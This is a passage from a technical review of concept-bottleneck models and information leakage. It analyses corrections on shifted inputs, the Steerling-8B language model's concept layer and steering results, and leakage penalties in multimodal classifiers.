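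These results show that leakage does not always prevent useful corrections, but they are not enough to show that a model with leakage is as interpretable as one without it.

The two concept AUCs measure only how well 22 scores match their labels. They would be the same if the label predictor ignored those scores and used only the 500 unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the usual measures may not detect whether a model reasons with concepts as an expert would, which is why he compares the weights.

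But a list of the five largest weights can miss a side channel that spreads its influence over many units. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 2 for some species, so together they add at most 10 to its score. If the 500 units each have a weight of 0.02 and a value of 1, they also add 10, and none of their weights comes near the top five. The units' values have no fixed upper limit, so small weights don't guarantee small effects. CCI, or switching the units off, would measure their influence more directly. The difference between 47.6% and 73.3% suggests that their influence is large.

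Misread attributes cause most of the independent CBM's errors, so the side channel's improvement probably comes partly from compensating for them, as well as from filling gaps in the list. A better encoder could reduce these errors without leakage.

### What a partial explanation leaves out

Espinosa Zarlenga replies to critics that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a CBM with hard concepts and no side channel predicts grade 2 when an unlisted cyst makes the correct grade 3, it cannot explain why 3 is correct, but it can fully explain why it predicted 2, since anyone with the concept values and the label predictor can repeat the calculation. A model with a side channel is more often right, but a user cannot reconstruct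 its answer.

This is true even of leakage that meets both of his conditions. In the example with the coins, the model reports a spur in both knees but predicts grade 3 for one and grade 2 for the other. The user cannot tell that a cyst made the difference. She can correct the spur, and the grade will change as it should, but she cannot check or correct the cyst.

He also argues that objections about interpretability are mostly unfalsifiable because the critics do not define the term. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but critics can give a definition that a model could fail. For example, they could require that a person who sees only the concept values can predict the model's answer. Researchers could measure how often people, or a classifier standing in for them, predict it correctly. A hard CBM without a side channel would pass by construction if its label predictor is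 simple enough to follow, while a hybrid CBM would fail whenever its unlabelled units determine the answer.

His practical point still holds despite these objections. A model that explains part of its prediction and responds to corrections may be more useful than one that explains everything and misidentifies half of the birds. *Leakage and Interpretability* is concerned with uses such as recommending cancer treatment, where a doctor has to know what a recommendation is based on. The two papers largely agree that CEMs contain extra information, but they differ on whether responding well to corrections makes up for not knowing what that information is.

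### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

A CBM without a side channel lets a person fully override the encoder when an image looks unfamiliar, an advantage that accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose X-rays look unlike those in the training data, the encoder may predict every concept wrongly. But if a radiologist corrects all of them, the label predictor receives only her values, so the X-ray's appearance no longer affects the prediction.

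In a CEM, the new scanner still matters, because the encoder computes both vectors of each concept from the X-ray. If the scanner changes knee A's vector for "spur present" from (1.0, 0.6) to (1.0, 3.0), the radiologist can correctly confirm the spur, but the label predictor still receives a second entry five times its normal size. This error remains even if she corrects every concept on the list. A side channel has the same weakness if corrections leave it unchanged.

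*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), also led by Espinosa Zarlenga, uses the term "leakage poisoning" for a failure on inputs unlike the training data, where leaked information stops concept-based models from improving as they should when an expert corrects them. Corrections to CEMs and hybrid CBMs preserve the leaked information, which helps these models when their concepts are incomplete but harms them on such inputs.

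The 2025 paper proposes a fix called MixCEM. It splits each concept's representation into a part that stands for the concept and a residual that holds the leaked information, and it drops residuals at random during training. The model is meant to use the residual when an input resembles the training data and otherwise rely on the concepts. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier designs on both familiar and shifted inputs, with and without corrections. How well this works for a particular hospital depends on whether the model detects that the new X-rays are unusual.

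In his 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga calls concerns about spurious shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. That is reasonable for encoder errors, which every design shares, but not for leakage poisoning, because a fully corrected CBM without a side channel does not have it.

Even on ordinary test data, *L*_int may not be enough to control a residual. One of his additional datasets has 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 photographs of each, so a residual could memorise the training images. He dropped 75% of the residual units at random during training so that the label predictor would rely more on the concepts. CREAM and MixCEM use the same basic method.

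### Accepting lower accuracy, or another kind of model

*Leakage and Interpretability* recommends deciding whether a concept-based model suits the task before training one. If the concept list proves incomplete and no more concept labels are available, it advises builders to conclude that the task is unsuited to a concept-based approach with that dataset. It also warns that concept embedding models (CEMs) may be unsuitable for high-risk uses, and that nobody has a general method for interpreting unnamed concepts and including them safely.

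A builder who follows this advice can still use an ordinary network and tell users that it doesn't explain its predictions. For some purposes, a hard CBM with known gaps in its concepts may be better. For example, if the model can identify only that a picture shows a top, it can output "top" and a person can decide whether it is a shirt or a T-shirt.

Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that many people would choose the less accurate model, and cites surveys in which people put accuracy before interpretability. Bogani and colleagues did not compare models with and without a side channel, so their experiments do not settle this question.

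A model trained with its side channel sometimes off, such as CREAM, can make each prediction twice, once with the side channel and once from the concepts alone. If both runs return "trouser", the concepts are enough to reach that answer. If the side channel changes "T-shirt" to "shirt", the program can tell the user that something outside the listed concepts determined the answer. The user would still not know what it was, but would know which predictions to check.

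## Language models with a concept layer

A classifier can give a vague answer such as "top", but a language model has to choose every word. In the sentence "The X-ray shows a bone spur on the left knee", concepts such as "orthopaedics" and "clinical tone" make "spur" more likely than "sonata", but they don't determine whether the knee is the left or the right one. Nobody could list enough concepts to settle every such choice, so some information has to reach the output without passing through the named concepts.

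The company Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on this premise, and announced it in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers built and tested it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start out blank.

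### A library of concepts from text

Earlier concept lists for text were narrow. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for particular classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject. Madsen and colleagues needed a broader list that covered web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code.

The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each and had a language model, Mistral Small, tag every chunk with short phrases, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Most describe content, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and a few describe tone and similar properties.

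A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled about 11 billion chunks to train Steerling. On chunks the smaller model had not been trained on, Mistral rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 on average, on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central. Concepts derived directly from the original tags had scored 3.50. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. Many of Steerling's training labels are therefore only loosely related to the text.

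### The study of concept names

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that means nothing to people. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues drew 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words most typical of each. They ranked words by lift, a word's frequency in chunks labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "cartilage" makes up one in every 200 words in chunks about arthritis and one in every 100,000 overall, its lift is 500.

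Nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list they received and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. In 55% of the 303 responses, the annotator found a recognisable concept, in 27% a borderline one, and in 17% an incoherent list.

In a second phase, which covered 34 of the 100 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several candidate names fitted a word list, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written.

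| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral's name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Raters preferred Mistral's name to a human one for the same list with a probability of 0.62. The comparison favoured Mistral somewhat, because it had named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, while the annotators had only the word list. Still, the wrong names scored much lower, so the raters were not simply approving any plausible name.

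The study supports the names as descriptions of groups of text, but it provides no evidence about Steerling's internal representations, because the word lists came from chunks that the labelling model had assigned to each concept. An annotator could agree that "arthritis" is the right name for a list even if Steerling's "arthritis" score responded to medical writing in general.

Madsen and colleagues use the study to justify a separate, automatic check of the trained model. For each sampled concept, they find the tokens that its vector makes most likely and have Mistral rate how well these match the concept's name. The average rating for the base model was 3.77 out of 5. Nobody in the human study rated those tokens, so the study does not show that people would agree with Mistral's ratings. The check also covers only the tokens a concept promotes, not when the concept becomes active.

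### Named concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

At each position in the text, a language model computes a hidden state *h*, which in Steerling is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies *h* by a vector *W*_y for each token *y* in its vocabulary to get that token's logit. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε.

The named part *k̂* is a weighted sum of concept vectors. Each named concept has one vector, which stays the same for every text, and a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The discovered part *û* works the same way for about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active at a time.

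Because the last step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = *k̂*·*W*_y + *û*·*W*_y + ε·*W*_y.

In an invented example, the logit for "spur" is 4.0. "Orthopaedics" contributes 1.8, "clinical tone" 0.2, the discovered concepts 1.2 and the remainder 0.8. If an analyst sets only the "orthopaedics" score to zero, the logit falls by exactly 1.8.

This exactness follows from the definition of the remainder. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the sum would be just as exact if someone shuffled all the names. The split also doesn't limit what information reaches the output, unlike the bottleneck in a CBM. Only training pushes the model to use the named concepts, and it does so in several ways:

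- A concept loss compares the named scores with the labels.
- A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the named ones leave out.
- An independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts.
- Dropout randomly removes some of the remainder, so the model cannot rely on it fully.

For part of the training, the model also receives the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions, which is meant to limit leakage.

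The labels apply to whole chunks, but the model scores every token. If *k*_t is a concept's score at token *t*, the concept loss uses

1 − ∏ₜ (1 − *k*_t),

the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A high score on any one of these tokens satisfies the loss, even if that token is a comma. The concept loss therefore does not teach the model which words express a concept.

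A critic argues in a forum post about *Steerling-8B* that training concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The additive design prevents active concepts from having no effect at all, since each one's term is part of the logit. But that term may be tiny, or the concept's name may be misleading. The post contains no measurements, and no independent test of Steerling-8B is known, so all the figures for the model come from Guide Labs.

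### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" by adding the absolute sizes of the named and discovered terms and dividing by the total for all three parts. It was 85% after the main training run, 88% after a further run on selected data and 89% after instruction tuning.

These percentages combine named and discovered concepts, so a high figure does not mean that a person could explain most of a prediction with named concepts. In the invented example, concept contribution is (2.0 + 1.2)/4.0 = 80%, but the named concepts supply only half of the logit. Absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named part contributes +5, the discovered part −4 and the remainder +1, concept contribution is 90%, but the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

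Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team trained smaller models without a remainder, capability fell enough that they kept it. These results are compatible because choosing among a few answers on a benchmark may not require information that matters for writing fluent text.

The evidence that the named scores detect their concepts is mixed. The concept loss on held-out text was 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. If the labels here are about as dense, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

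Guide Labs' AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts is better evidence, but with so many concepts it still leaves many false alarms. If the figure holds within a single chunk, a concept that is present would on average rank below about 1,300 that are absent. If the test's reference labels come from the same labelling model, a high AUC means that Steerling reproduces that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

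None of the paper's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage in the named scores. The independence loss comes closest, but it only detects linear correlation between the named part and the discovered part, so an "arthritis" score could carry information about the patient's age without raising the loss. The loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning, so by this measure the two parts became less separate.

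Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability improves with scale. In their smaller models, all four measures improved as training used more computation, but whether Steerling's independence loss of 1.55 looks better or worse than expected depends on the formula used to predict it. A formula based on computation alone predicted 2.16, so the actual loss looks better than expected. A formula that treated model size and amount of data separately fit the smaller models' results much better (an *R*² of 0.94 instead of 0.75) and predicted 0.62, so the actual loss looks much worse than expected.

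### Steering through a named concept

Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the hidden state at every position that is still blank, in all layers from a chosen one onwards. Unlike an intervention in a CBM, this change passes through many layers and can affect other concepts on the way.

The researchers tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each generated text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it was written. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either is low.

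| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main training run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main training run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main training run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it lowered quality. Even after further training, steering had about the same harmonic mean as prompting the earlier version of the model.

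For about a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, adding the concept's vector to the earlier version of the model did not activate the concept's score at any strength. The researchers attribute this to the model not having been trained with added vectors, so they added short training phases on about 400 million tokens, each labeled with a concept. These phases rewarded the model for raising the score of an added concept and for producing words typical of it. In a shorter trial run, this training raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14, but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24.

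Steering with a named concept is useful if it reliably has the intended effect. But after this training, successful steering is weaker evidence that the model uses the concept the same way without steering.

Steerling's 33,732 named vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, so steering towards one concept also shifts others, as with CAVs. Madsen and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to suppress "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its contribution from the logits. This made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits. They solved it by lowering only the logits that the concept raises. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates adding, suppressing and combining concepts, but only with selected examples, which do not show how often these methods work.

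### The cost in capability

The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size and no concept layer. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base model, average score | Instruction-tuned model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
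| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model is within about 10% of the others on average, and point out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That fits the group's average, but OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. After instruction tuning, Steerling trails the three strongest models by 18 to 22 points. One of them, LLaDA, is also a diffusion model, so diffusion alone does not explain the gap.

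The concept layer may not explain the result either. The researchers found that they had hidden too many tokens late in the main training run, which hurt performance on a test of general knowledge, and that their data contained too little mathematics and code. To isolate the layer's effect, they would need to compare their model with an eight-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the layer.

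They made that comparison with smaller models, training versions with and without the layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation, not a growing penalty. But Steerling used roughly 760 times as much computation as the largest ordinary models in this comparison, so any estimate of the layer's effect on performance at Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

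The fitted curves are also hard to interpret. For models that write one token after another, the estimated lower limit of the prediction error was 1.86 without a concept layer and 1.19 with one. This difference more likely comes from the layer's declining share of the parameters than from the layer eventually making models better at predicting text. The layer takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling, so the smallest models start with a handicap that shrinks as they grow. The researchers give the same explanation for the steeper curves.

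### Leakage tests on text and image classifiers

Researchers have tested leakage more directly in classifiers that read text. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-CBM, which predicts concepts from a text and an image together. One task is to sort news articles into sports, music, food and technology using 195 concepts. The training loss includes a penalty based on the concepts-task leakage (CTL) score. The label predictor gives each concept a curve instead of a single weight, so the concept's influence can level off at high scores.

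The table shows results for the news articles with the smaller of two CLIP models. Label-free CBM here is an adaptation based on work by Oikarinen and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. CT-CBM uses a side channel during training and removes it afterwards.

| Model | Accuracy | Concept error | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 98.5% | – | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 1.806 | 0.388 |
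| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.296 | 0.377 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 |

The penalty removed most of the leakage and reduced accuracy only slightly. Early in training, for example, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, even though the concept is no reason to distinguish them. Later in training, the three groups had nearly the same scores. When Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the reference values, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving. CT-CBM got worse, and Label-free CBM hardly changed.

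The concept errors are less fair to Label-free CBM because its training ignores the scale of the scores, while the error measure penalises differences in scale. The reference values come from CLIP and a text-similarity model, so a low error shows agreement with those models rather than with people. f-CBM did not always leak least, contrary to the paper's claim. On 15 bird species with the larger CLIP model, its CTL was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for the independent CBM.

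These results come from a different research group than the original Label-free CBM and the work by Sun and colleagues. However, they apply to an adapted classifier, so they do not show how well Sun and colleagues' own models detect concepts or respond to steering.

The same leakage test would be difficult to apply to Steerling. In the news task, the test compares how much information a score and its label each give about the answer, which is one of four. Steerling chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every position, and most of its concept labels cover a whole chunk. If the "orthopaedics" score rose just before the word "spur", it would give more information about the next token than the chunk's label does. Under CTL, this would count as leakage, even though users would want a score to follow the concept from word to word. A fair test would need concept labels for individual tokens, like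 those Madsen and colleagues made for the steering phases.
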